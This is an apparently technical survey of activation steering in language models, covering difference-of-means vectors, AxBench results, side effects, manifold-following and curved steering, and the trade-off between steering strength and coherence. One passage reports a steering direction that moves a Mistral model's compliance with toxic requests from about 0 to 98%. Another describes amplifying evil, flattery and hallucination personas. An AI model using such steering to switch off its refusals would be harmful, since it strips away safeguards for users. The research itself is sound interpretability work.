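| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Finetuning, LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Finetuning, LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
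| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The classifier and the difference of means were equally good detectors, but the difference of means got more than twice the steering score. Even so, its average was only 0.239. A response that avoids a zero on all three points gets at least 1, so at least three quarters of the responses scored zero on at least one of them. Prompting scored far higher, about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma and 1.07 on the larger one, and its lead grew with the size of the model.

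ReFT-r1 also adds a single direction to the activations, but it does considerably better than the difference of means. Wu and colleagues trained it both to detect the concept and to make the model write the example responses. Training for the output wasn't enough by itself, since a vector they trained only to raise the probability of the example responses scored 0.026, the lowest of all.

AxBench tests whether a method can work a concept into an answer about something else. None of its three scores measures whether everything else stays the same, as it should in a counterfactual explanation. A steered response could get full marks even if it shared almost nothing with the unsteered one.

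Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because many of the labels were poor. Wu and colleagues had acknowledged this possibility, since the automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen took their labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they chose the tag that best matched the posts that often activated it. They then discarded features with little apparent influence on the output and kept the 50 best matches from each site.

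On several sites, the features Jørgensen and Hansen selected scored about as well on the larger Gemma as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and still scored higher. The claim in the reply's subtitle that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines" holds for baselines such as the difference of means but not for prompting. The comparison is also uneven, because they chose concepts that had a well-matched feature, while the other methods were tested on all 500. Someone explaining a restaurant classifier can't choose concepts this way. They need a feature for rude waiters, which the autoencoder may not have learned.

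Their results still suggest that labels based on where a feature fires can be useful for steering, since performance dropped only modestly when they left out the check on a feature's influence on the output. Such labels may work better for topics than for tones of voice. Amplifying a feature that fires on words about baseball will probably produce words about baseball, but it's less obvious how amplifying a feature that fires on disclaimers should change a model's voice.

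### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average steering score can hide inputs on which the effect is reversed. Braun measured this using 500 new questions for each behaviour. For each question, Braun took the score the model gives the answer token showing the behaviour before it answers, subtracted the score of the other answer token, and checked whether steering raised or lowered the difference.

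Steering pushed the model away from the intended behaviour on about a third of the questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour, and at 50% steering is as likely to push the wrong way as the right way. Sampling noise can't explain this, because Braun compared the scores directly without sampling any tokens.

Braun's thesis follows up a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, who found the same problem and traced part of it to the models' preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". They also found that behaviours that were hard to steer in Llama 2 tended to be hard to steer in Qwen, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to one model.

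Two measurements of the training activations helped to predict which behaviours would steer badly. One is how closely the individual differences match their average in direction. In the four-review example, both pairs differ by exactly (2, 0), so they match it perfectly. If the long pair had differed by (−1, 1) instead, the average would have been (0.5, 0.5), which is at 45 degrees to the other pair's difference and at right angles to the long pair's. Adding that average would not move the long rude review toward its friendly version.

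Individual differences that point in different directions also partly cancel, which makes their average shorter. A typical individual difference was about twice as long as the average vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. So even for the most steerable behaviours, much of the difference between the two answers was specific to the question.

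The other measurement is how far apart the two groups lie along the concept direction. Braun divided the distance between group averages by the spread within the groups. Behaviours with a high ratio had larger steering effects and fewer reversed inputs. Classifiers separated the groups with little or no overlap even for behaviours that were hard to steer, which is expected because a flat boundary can nearly always separate 1,000 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels.

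Braun tried adding instructions and worked examples to the prompts when collecting the activations. This made the differences agree more closely, but 29% to 43% of the test questions still moved the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt. Braun concludes that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction, perhaps because the model represents them along a curve or differently in different contexts.

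These measurements come from one model, and they predict which behaviours are risky rather than which inputs will go wrong. Anyone who steers a review towards friendliness therefore has to check that the result is friendlier before using it to explain a classifier.

### Correlated concepts and side effects

A difference of means includes every property that differs between the two groups on average. Going from a short review to a long one adds (2, 2) in the four-review example, and going from rude to friendly adds (2, 0). If 80% of the friendly reviews are long but only 30% of the rude ones are, the difference of means becomes

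v = (2, 0) + (0.8 − 0.3) × (2, 2) = (3, 1).

Steering with this vector makes a review friendlier and also moves it halfway from short to long. If the classifier's rating then changes, the length could be the reason. Similarly, a gender direction computed from biographies can also include occupation.

Balancing the groups removes the extra term. For example, length cancels out if the same share of friendly and rude reviews is long. Pairs of reviews that differ only in tone are even better. However, people can only balance the properties they think of.

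Von Rütte and colleagues found this kind of mixing in their appropriateness direction. It was meant to make the model better at deciding when to refuse, but it raised or lowered the model's willingness to comply with any request, harmless or toxic. With the best settings on a Mistral model, it could move the compliance rate from about 0 to 98%.

This is odd, because they had written both a compliant reply and a refusal for each prompt. If half the prompts are toxic, then half the appropriate replies and half the inappropriate ones are compliant, so compliance should cancel out of a difference of means. An uneven split between toxic and harmless prompts would prevent it from cancelling fully, but the paper doesn't establish the cause. The paper also notes that Zou and colleagues had earlier changed compliance by steering towards happiness, an effect that is even harder to predict from the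 concept's name.

Choosing directions that are nearly at right angles doesn't rule out side effects either. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen took three such features from Qwen, all related to philosophy or wonder. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left a recipe for tomato soup intact. When they subtracted all three, some recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes in place of content. This happened in 7 of 72 responses across all the prompts.

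Three pushes together distort the activation more than one does, so they also tried random directions that caused the same amount of distortion. Only 6 of the 2,400 responses had the same fault. They then tested five other sets of three features to see whether these would be as harmless as random directions or do damage of their own. None produced the placeholder codes, but all caused more obvious breakdowns, such as loops, than the original three did.

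It would be useful to know about side effects before steering. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict them for 300 SAE features in each of four models. For a small push along a feature's direction d, the change in some later feature j is roughly

α × (g_j · d),

where g_j is the gradient, which describes how feature j responds to small changes in the activation. A direction that overlaps with many of these gradients will disturb many later features.

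Duan measured how inconsistently the same push changed the token scores across contexts, and how many later features it disturbed relative to the size of its effect on the token scores. The predictors of these side effects came from measurements that require no steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours and how much the direction would change the token scores if it went straight to the output.

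Together these predicted side effects better than how often or how strongly a feature fires. The best single predictor in GPT-2 was closeness to neighbouring directions, which had a correlation of 0.47 with the number of features disturbed. In Llama 3.1 8B it was the direct effect on the token scores, with a correlation of 0.46.

Duan then used the predictions to pick features that the method hadn't seen and steered them on new text. In Llama, the features the method rated cleanest disturbed about a quarter fewer later features than those it rated worst, but they were no more consistent. In Pythia-70M they were more consistent but disturbed no fewer later features, and in Gemma the benefit was very small. GPT-2 was the only model where they did better on both measures. Duan looked at token scores and later features after a single push, so we don't yet know how well the predictions carry over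 to whole texts.

In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), features crowded by close neighbours tended to respond at lower steering strengths, although the correlations were weak to moderate. How often features fired together did not reliably predict the strength needed. If this holds in the same models as Duan's result for GPT-2, the features that are easiest to steer will also tend to disturb the most other features.

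## Why a straight line between two activations can leave the region the model uses

Adding more of a concept direction moves an activation along a straight line. Braun suspected that some behaviours are hard to steer because the model represents them along a curve. If so, a straight line between two ordinary activations can pass through activations that no ordinary text produces.

The activation manifold is the region where researchers think activations from ordinary text lie. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent that looks flat up close, as the Earth's surface does. An activation outside this region is called off-manifold, and the model's later layers may respond to it unpredictably.

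### Seven weekdays on a circle

A toy model might have activations of only two numbers and place the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1. A single number, the angle, specifies a point on the circle, so the circle is a one-dimensional manifold in a two-dimensional space.

If we rotate the circle so that Tuesday lies at (0.223, 0.975) and Friday at (0.223, −0.975), the midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.223, 0), only 0.22 from the centre. This midpoint doesn't represent any particular day, because the nearest days, Wednesday and Thursday, are each 0.81 away, almost as far as neighbouring days are from each other (0.87).

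The straight path from Tuesday to Friday also passes the days in between quickly. It is nearest to Tuesday for the first 36% of its length, to Wednesday and then Thursday for 14% each, and to Friday for the last 36%. A path around the circle is nearest to Wednesday and Thursday for a third of its length each. Short moves are much less of a problem because a straight step to the next day hardly leaves the circle. The midpoint between Tuesday and Wednesday, for example, is 0.90 from the centre.

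A vector that works from one starting point can also fail from another. Adding v = (0, −1.95) to Tuesday gives Friday. Adding v to Wednesday, at (0.901, 0.434), should give Saturday, which is also three days later. Instead it gives (0.901, −1.516), which is 1.76 from the centre and nearer to Friday than to Saturday. No single concept direction works from every day, though rotating by three sevenths of a turn would.

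### Following the curve in Llama

Engels and colleagues had already found in 2024 that language models' activations for weekdays form a circle. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether steering works better when it follows such curves. They gave Llama 3.1 8B four kinds of simple addition:

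- 49 questions about weekdays, such as which day comes four days after Monday
- 84 similar questions about months
- 48 about letters of the alphabet
- 909 about ages, such as how old Bob is if he is five years older than Alice, who is seven

For each question, they recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They reduced its 4,096 numbers to 64 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They then averaged the reduced activations of all questions with the same correct answer, which gave seven points for the weekdays, and drew a smooth curve (a spline) through the points. The curve closes into a loop for weekdays and months but stays open for letters and ages.

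They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the model's probability for each of the seven days and its total probability for all other tokens, which gave eight numbers. When the answer is Friday, the model gives Friday most of the probability and Thursday and Saturday much of the rest, so the outputs also form a loop. Before fitting the curve, they took the square root of each probability, which makes the ordinary distance between two points proportional to the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

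Distances between answers along the activation curve correlated strongly with their distances along the output curve (0.89 to 0.999). Straight-line distances between activations were less strongly correlated with distances along the output curve, with a correlation of only 0.36 for ages.

To steer from an average activation h₀ to another, h₁, one can take the straight path

π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁,

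where t goes from 0 to 1. This equals h₀ + t(h₁ − h₀), so it is ordinary steering with h₁ − h₀ as the concept direction and t as the steering strength. Wurgaft and colleagues call it linear steering. Manifold steering instead moves the position along the curve:

π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

Here u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the endpoints along the curve, and s maps a position to an activation. In the idealised example, u is the angle and s(u) = (cos u, sin u). To find the halfway point between Tuesday and Friday, manifold steering averages their angles, which gives a point on the circle between Wednesday and Thursday.

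The researchers took 50 points on each path. They put each point into the model in place of its own activation at the last token, let the remaining layers run, and recorded the output probabilities p. To measure how unnatural an output was, they found the nearest point q on the output curve and computed

−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …),

which is 0 when p and q are identical and grows as they overlap less. They added up the results for all 50 points.

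| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight path scored about 2.8 times worse on average, but for weekdays both scores are small. Dividing by 50 gives 0.007 per point along the curve and 0.019 along the straight line, so p and q overlapped by about 99% on the curve and 98% on the line. These averages include the two ends of each path and pairs of neighbouring days, where the straight line hardly leaves the curve. For ages, the overlap was about 90% along the curve and 76% along the straight line.

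Two features of the experiment make the difference harder to interpret. First, linear steering replaced all 4,096 numbers of the activation, while manifold steering replaced only the 64 PCA components and kept everything else from the original question. Some of manifold steering's advantage may therefore come from changing less of the activation rather than from following a curve. Second, the measure depends on a fitted curve. No question has an answer between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the "natural" outputs between those days are interpolated.

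### Why the probability jumps

Along the curve, the probability moved through the answers in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it often jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of that line, tokens unrelated to the question sometimes got more probability than any single answer.

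Suppose the model scores each day on the circle by multiplying each of the activation's two coordinates by the day's matching coordinate, adding the products, and multiplying the sum by ten. Suppose also that an unrelated word always scores 3. At Wednesday's position, Wednesday scores 10 and gets 95% of the probability, while the unrelated word gets less than 0.1%. At the midpoint between Tuesday and Friday, Wednesday and Thursday score only 2.0 each, so they get 19% each and the unrelated word gets 52%.

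In this flat example, the middle days still score higher than Tuesday and Friday along a short stretch of the line. When a curve bends through many dimensions, the middle answers can lie so much farther from the straight line that it misses them altogether.

The same thing happened in a small video model that Wurgaft and colleagues trained to predict the next frame as a car tries to drive out of a valley. When they moved the model's latent vector in a straight line between two positions of the car, the decoded frames showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car, which then jumped to its destination. When they followed the curved path, the frames showed the car driving smoothly up the hill. A viewer can see that something is wrong with a blurred car. The error is harder to notice in text because a language model has to output a specific token, and a reader who sees "Friday" can't tell that it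 was picked from a nearly even set of probabilities.

### Working backwards from the outputs

A smooth curve through seven averages is weak evidence by itself, because one can draw a smooth curve through any seven points. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore ran the experiment in reverse, which they call pullback. They chose a path along the output curve, such as from Thursday to Sunday, and took 20 sets of probabilities from it. They then searched for activations that would make the model produce those probabilities, starting from a straight line and adjusting 32 of the 64 PCA components.

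The paths the search found bent towards the activation curve. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the match with R², which is 1 if a path lies exactly on the curve. For weekdays it was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. Months and letters gave similar results, but for ages it was only 0.47, compared with 0.24. The search optimized only for the outputs, so this is evidence that the curve in the activations affects what the model writes.

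The evidence is clearest for weekdays, because that search had no penalty on the length of the activations. In the other three tasks, the search could drift towards unusually long vectors, so the researchers added a small penalty to keep each activation's length close to the lengths at the two ends. On a circle, such a penalty favours the arc regardless of the outputs, because the middle of a straight line is closer to the centre. The need for a penalty also suggests that activations far from the curve can produce ordinary outputs.

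### Changing one property without another

On a curved manifold, a straight step can disturb other properties even when the chosen one ends up where it should.

Llama 3.2 1B can learn a distribution of numbers from its prompt. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave it long lists of random whole numbers, each drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched that list's distribution. When the distributions had a standard deviation of 100 and means from 300 to 700, the model's activations lay along a curve.

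The researchers then took the difference between the mean activations for 300 and 700 and added half of it to the activations for 300, aiming for a mean of 500 with the same standard deviation. The mean moved to 500, but the probabilities spread out far more than they should have. Following a spline through the average activations kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

A distribution can have the right mean and still be wrong. If half the numbers come from a distribution with mean 300 and half from one with mean 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, the overall mean is 500 and the standard deviation is 224, but few of the numbers are near 500. Similarly, a steered model could write reviews with the intended average tone by alternating between gushing and furious ones.

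A wide spread of predictions can be natural. When Sarfati and colleagues changed the mean of the numbers in a list from 300 to 700, the model's predictions widened for about 300 numbers before settling. That widening was reasonable because the evidence in the prompt had changed, whereas after steering it was a side effect. An activation that leaves the manifold for one set of properties may enter a region that the model uses for something else.

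A linear classifier trained to tell apart the neighbouring means 300 and 350 worked less and less well on pairs farther up the scale, because the useful direction changes along the curve. Steering in a single direction taken from such classifiers' weights also distorted the distribution. Changing the direction gradually kept the spread stable, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

A two-dimensional manifold can allow separate control of two properties. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned ordinary words such as "film" and "rain" to the points of a five-by-five grid and gave Llama a 2,048-word prompt that followed a random walk between neighbouring points. The model's activations came to form a curved sheet that matched the grid. Moving along the sheet in one direction changed the horizontal position but hardly affected the vertical one. Straight paths again produced jumps. The model can't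 have learned this grid in training, so the right path can depend on the prompt.

### When a curved path helps

A straight line between two activations strays further from the manifold when the manifold bends more between them. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) measures this bending by dividing the distance along the manifold by the straight-line distance. On the weekday circle, the ratio is 1.38 from Tuesday to Friday but only 1.03 from Tuesday to Wednesday.

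Their own method computes new coordinates for each activation from products of its original numbers, takes a straight step in those coordinates, and estimates which activation corresponds to the result. The step is usually curved in the original space, so its direction and length depend on where it starts. This method doesn't need an ordered list of answers.

Raval and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, with two groups of points on a sphere whose curvature they could set. At low curvature, straight and curved steering did about equally well. At high curvature, straight steering pushed points far from the data, while curved steering kept them about three times closer. But in this test, higher curvature also means a smaller sphere, so a straight step of the same length overshoots by more. Some of the damage comes from steps that are too long, so a lower steering strength could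 reduce it.

The results in language models were less consistent. On multiple-choice questions, curved steering usually changed the answers more than straight steering did. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, it raised the probability of the power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. For written answers, another language model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each one showed a trait. The table gives the average increase.

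| Trait | Llama, straight | Llama, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

Straight steering made Llama much ruder than curved steering did, but the opposite happened in Phi. The scores measure only how strong the trait is. A rude response that ignores the question can score as high as one that answers it, so we can't use the table to tell which method would make better counterfactuals.

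Experiments with longer conversations give some support for curved paths. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) collected average activations for about 2,000 personas, such as a paediatrician who avoids conflict, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and found the shortest routes between personas along these links. They then steered the models to points along a smoothed version of each route and generated at least 20 turns of dialogue at each point.

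For the quarter of tested pairs whose route differed most from a straight line, the curved path made Llama's responses more consistent with one another. Their average similarity, measured with a separate text encoder, was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the straight path. For the quarter with the straightest routes, the two paths did about equally well. Repetitive responses would also score high on this measure, but people also rated the dialogues for naturalness, giving the curved paths 3.82 out of 5 and the straight ones 3.41.

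A route that has to go from one sampled persona to the next will usually be longer than a straight line even if the space is flat, so a route's length doesn't measure curvature alone. The better ratings do suggest that it helps to stay near activations the model has actually produced.

### From weekdays to the tone of a paragraph

Wurgaft and colleagues knew the order of the answers in advance, since Wednesday comes between Tuesday and Thursday. But there is no agreed sequence from "rude" to "friendly". One route might go through "indifferent" and another through "polite but cold". Star ratings would give restaurant reviews an order, but they combine service, food and price, so a curve through them would change all three.

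Their outputs were also easy to compare, because nearly all the probability belonged to a short list of answers. The tone of a review, by contrast, depends on many words, so no single token's probabilities describe it. The right curve might also change as the text gets longer. Wurgaft and colleagues say that abstract concepts, such as refusal and flattery, and outputs longer than one token still need testing.

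Results from single-token answers don't always carry over to longer text, even with ordinary steering. Raj took models that had been tested on multiple-choice questions, steered them and scored their free-form answers. Flattery behaved as expected, with an average score of 1.35 after negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 after positive steering. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. In 12 of 288 matched sets of answers, at least one answer failed to end within 4,096 tokens. Choosing a better path may not solve the separate problem of keeping a long steered text coherent.

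Steering in a straight line can still work well for tone, even where the concepts form a circle. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-of-means vector for each of 27 emotions from human-labelled texts. They then found two straight axes in these vectors, one from unpleasant to pleasant and one from calm to excited. On the plane formed by these axes, the emotions lay in a rough circle, with joy and gratitude opposite sadness and grief.

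Sun and colleagues steered along straight lines in the plane while the models answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts. The tone changed steadily with the steering strength. At full strength, the pleasantness of the text rose by 0.75 or fell by 0.73 on a five-point scale, depending on the direction. The models always picked the most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the change.

Perhaps this works because the middle of the emotion circle isn't empty. Plenty of ordinary text is neither happy nor sad, while no day of the week lies halfway between all the others. If so, to tell whether a straight line will leave the region the model uses, we need to know what lies inside the circle, not just that the activations form one.

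Steering in a straight line still had side effects here. Making the text more pleasant also raised its excitement by 0.49 points, and making it more unpleasant raised it by 0.22. People also tend to rate strongly emotional words as more exciting, so this link may come from language itself rather than from a badly chosen path. Steering towards calm raised the refusal rate on one set of test prompts from 20% to 86%, so a calmer version of a text made this way could differ from the original in much more than calmness.

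### Whether the activations form a manifold at all

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) explicitly don't claim that a smooth activation manifold exists. Their data for each task consist of a limited number of facts (only 49 for the weekday task), each in about 21 wordings, so the activations form clusters with gaps between them. These data can't show whether a smooth curve continues through the gaps. They claim only that a curve can be a useful approximation, and that steering along it changes the output more smoothly.

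They also wanted a method that needs only a list of the possible answers, such as the names of the seven days, and not the correct answer for each question or the order of the answers. Their method trains an encoder to turn each activation into a shorter vector, so that the distance between two vectors matches the Hellinger distance between the language model's output probabilities for the two activations. If two activations lead to nearly the same probabilities, the encoder places them close together, however far apart they were originally. The method then looks for the shortest path between two activations, measuring length by the distances between the encoder's vectors.

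Oozeer and colleagues repeated the four addition tasks in Llama 3.1 8B and compared their method with a straight line and a labelled spline. The table shows how far the outputs deviated from the output curve. Wurgaft and colleagues used a different scale, so these values can only be compared with each other.

| Task | Straight line | Labelled spline | Learned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
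| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The learned path was the most natural for weekdays and months and the least natural for letters and ages, which have many more possible answers. It was also the best at reaching its destination. On weekdays, the target day was the model's top answer at the end of 76% of the learned paths, compared with 29% for each of the other two methods. A method that barely changes the output can score well on naturalness, and Oozeer and colleagues think this partly explains why the other methods scored better on letters and ages.

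The straight line and the labelled spline scored almost the same here, although the spline had been clearly better in the experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues. This time both methods replaced only the 64 PCA components, which removes the earlier difference in how much each one changed. But on weekdays, a day of the week was the model's top answer at only about 4% of the points on either path, so neither method steered well enough to fairly test whether the path's shape matters. This is hard to reconcile with the result from Wurgaft and colleagues, who moved the model through the days in order by replacing the same number of components.

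The learned path has the opposite advantage, because it replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation. When Oozeer and colleagues trained versions of their encoder on the 64 components instead, none of the versions they tested on weekdays and months steered the model better than the straight line. Comparing the learned path with a straight one that also replaces the full activation would show how much of the improvement comes from the path's shape, but they leave that comparison to future work.

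## How steering strength trades the concept against coherence

The steering strength α sets how far to move along the chosen direction and path. A very small α often leaves the text unchanged. A larger α brings in the concept while the text still makes sense. At still higher values, the model starts to ramble or repeat itself, and the concept can fade again.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, give examples of the whole progression. They computed a difference-of-means vector for each of six personas, including "humorous" and "loser" (defeatist and sure of failure), and added α times that vector at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. The system prompt already asked for the persona, so the answers show some of the trait even at α = 0. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherency. A coherency score of 50 means the answer rambles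 but roughly makes sense.

| α | Loser: trait | Loser: coherency | Humorous: trait | Humorous: coherency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8 | 89.5 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1 | 89.1 | 70.8 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 90.1 | 58.8 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 94.9 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 95.8 | 37.1 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

In one example, the loser persona advises someone who has missed a deadline. Without steering, the advice is to blame unexpected complications and move on. At a steering strength of α = 1, the text refers more to bad luck and still reads well enough. By α = 2.5, it rambles about "cosmic alignment" and a "bucket of disappointment".

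The humorous answers are about recycling. The first mixes jokes with usable advice, such as flattening cardboard boxes. At α = 1, mentions of film stars replace much of the advice, and at α = 2 the answer mostly repeats the word "like" and isn't funny. The prompt had already made the model humorous, so steering could add little and mostly made the answers worse. Each row comes from one answer per persona, so another run would give somewhat different scores.

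### A formula for the trade-off

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, divide the effect of steering into two parts. Preference is the model's leaning towards the concept. Utility is its ability to give a coherent answer that is on topic and follows the instructions. To measure them, the researchers take two prepared answers to the same prompt, A₊ with the concept and A₋ with its opposite, and compute the probability the model gives to each. They assume that

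P(A₊) = U × P(prefers the concept)

P(A₋) = U × P(prefers the opposite),

where U is the utility and the two preference probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the first line by the second removes U, and adding the lines removes the preference:

preference log-odds = log(P(A₊) / P(A₋))

utility log-odds = log(U / (1 − U)), with U = P(A₊) + P(A₋)

Suppose a model gives a friendly review a probability of 0.03 and a rude one 0.01. U is their total probability, 0.04, and the preference for friendliness is the friendly review's share of that total, 0.75. If steering changes the two probabilities to 0.018 and 0.002, the preference rises to 0.9, but U halves to 0.02 and the friendly review itself becomes less likely.

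Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility at many steering strengths α in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Preference rose roughly linearly for small α, then levelled off. Utility was highest near α = 0 and fell in both directions. The curves had similar shapes when they fine-tuned some of the model's weights and scaled the change up or down, so the trade-off isn't peculiar to steering vectors.

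Their explanation is that steering pushes activations off the manifold, where the later layers process them less reliably. They represent this with a validity factor D, which is 1 on the manifold and shrinks towards 0 away from it:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

preference log-odds = (aα + b) × D(α) + c

utility log-odds = d × D(α) + e

Here α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation would lie on the manifold, and L and p determine how quickly D falls. All three take separate values for positive and negative α. The number a measures how well the steering vector lines up with the model's own direction for the concept. The utility formula has no such term because Xu and colleagues assume the steering vector doesn't point along the direction for utility.

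For example, if α₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, a = 1 and b = c = 0, then D is 0.8 at α = 1, 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.2 at α = 4. The preference log-odds, αD, therefore rise from 0.8 to 1 and then fall back to 0.8. Raising α from 2 to 4 weakens the concept and lowers utility. With p = 0.5, preference would level off instead, and with a smaller p it would keep rising.

The formulas fit the measurements closely. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was at least 0.83 for preference and 0.96 for utility. However, the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers and the utility formula has eight, which is enough to fit many smooth curves. A harder test is to keep the fitted numbers and predict the results for new examples. For steering vectors, the utility formula's R² on this test was at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 cases and 0.37 in the other. The preference formula was less reliable, with R² ranging from 0.99 down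 to −0.14. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always predicting the average. For scaled weight changes, the worst R² was −12.

Xu and colleagues did not measure how far the activations were from a manifold. They assume that larger pushes move activations further from it on average, and they infer D from the same output curves that D is supposed to explain. Other causes could produce similar curves. For example, later layers rescale each activation to a standard size before using it, so once αv is much longer than h, increasing α further changes little. That would flatten both curves whether or not there is a manifold.

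The paper's measure of utility, U, is also narrower than its name suggests. U is the probability of two prepared answers, so it partly measures whether the model keeps to those answers, and it falls if the model switches to a third that is just as good.

Xu and colleagues used the analysis to train a better steering vector, which widens the gap between the two answers while keeping both probable. On ten AxBench concepts in Gemma, it scored 1.65 out of 2 for concept, relevance and fluency combined, compared with 1.06 for the difference of means and 1.56 for the best of the other trained vectors. The method needs matched pairs of answers for training, and the test had only eight prompts per concept.

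### Amplifying a trait does more damage than suppressing it

In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, Izawa and colleagues found that coherence fell sooner and more steeply when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed it. This is probably because suppressing an evil or clownish persona brings the model closer to its usual way of writing, while amplifying one pushes it towards text it rarely produces. Strong enough suppression also damages the text.

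This could mislead someone using steered reviews to explain a classifier. If the ruder versions are less coherent than the friendlier ones, the classifier may react more strongly to them because of the broken text.

Common benchmarks showed little of the damage. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, stayed within 0.5% of their original level for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the written answers were incoherent. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, declined only modestly, and at higher strengths than coherency did.

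Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected each token is to a language model, was no better a guide. Izawa and colleagues measured the steered text's perplexity under the unsteered model. In Qwen, amplification and suppression raised perplexity by similar amounts but did not lower coherency equally. Perplexity followed coherency more closely in Llama. Repetition may be part of the problem, since after a long run of "like", another "like" is easy to predict.

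The coherency score is more reliable, but mainly for large differences. Three people judged which answer in each pair was more coherent, and they agreed with the scoring model 92% of the time. In each pair, one answer had scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30, so we can't tell from this test whether the score detects the small losses of coherence that would matter in a short review.

### Steering three attention heads

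An activation is a running total of what all the earlier blocks have added. Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering this total disturbs information unrelated to the persona, so they looked for where the persona first enters it. Each attention block consists of several heads, which gather information separately and add their results together. For each head, they computed the dot product of its contribution to the persona vector with the persona vector of the whole block. A large dot product means that the head supplies much of the persona.

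For nearly every persona, the same three attention heads stood out in layer 20 of Qwen, and another three in layer 14 of Llama. The exception was hallucination in Qwen, which relied on three heads in layer 19. Switching off the high-scoring heads in a few such layers made the personas much weaker but hardly affected coherence.

The researchers then compared steering these heads with steering the full activation. They averaged the highest trait scores each method could reach while keeping coherency at 80 or more. When they steered Qwen toward humor from a neutral prompt, the average was 61 with the three heads and 18 or 30 with the full activation, depending on where in the layer they added the vector. Steering the heads scored highest in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama.

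All three exceptions in Llama involved amplifying undesirable traits (evil, flattery and hallucination). Steering the heads towards such traits also sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more than steering the full activation did. In larger models, the suitable heads were spread over several layers, which makes them harder to find. The method extends the useful range of α, but even with three heads, coherency eventually collapsed.

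### Steering only the tokens that need it

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) kept the full activation but steered only some of the tokens. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt telling it to hide its mistakes or dismiss people's feelings, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering.

They trained a linear classifier to separate good responses from bad ones and used its weights as the concept direction. Each token's activation has a position ρ along this direction, and the classifier's boundary lies at some position m. Fixed steering moves every token by the same amount. The two selective methods leave a token alone if ρ is above m. Below m, the target method moves it to a chosen position s, and the mirror method moves it to

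ρ' = ρ + 2α(m − ρ).

With the boundary at m = 0, fixed steering by 4 moves tokens at −3, −0.5 and 2 to 1, 3.5 and 6, even though the last was already above the boundary. The mirror method with α = 1 moves the first two to 3 and 0.5 and leaves the third at 2. Herbster and colleagues used α = 3 or 4 in their experiments. At α = 4, the method still leaves tokens above the boundary unchanged, but a token below it ends up seven times as far above the boundary as it had been below.

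The table gives the results at the chosen settings. A language model scored honesty, compassion and coherence from 0 to 100, and the MMLU figures come from a separate test.

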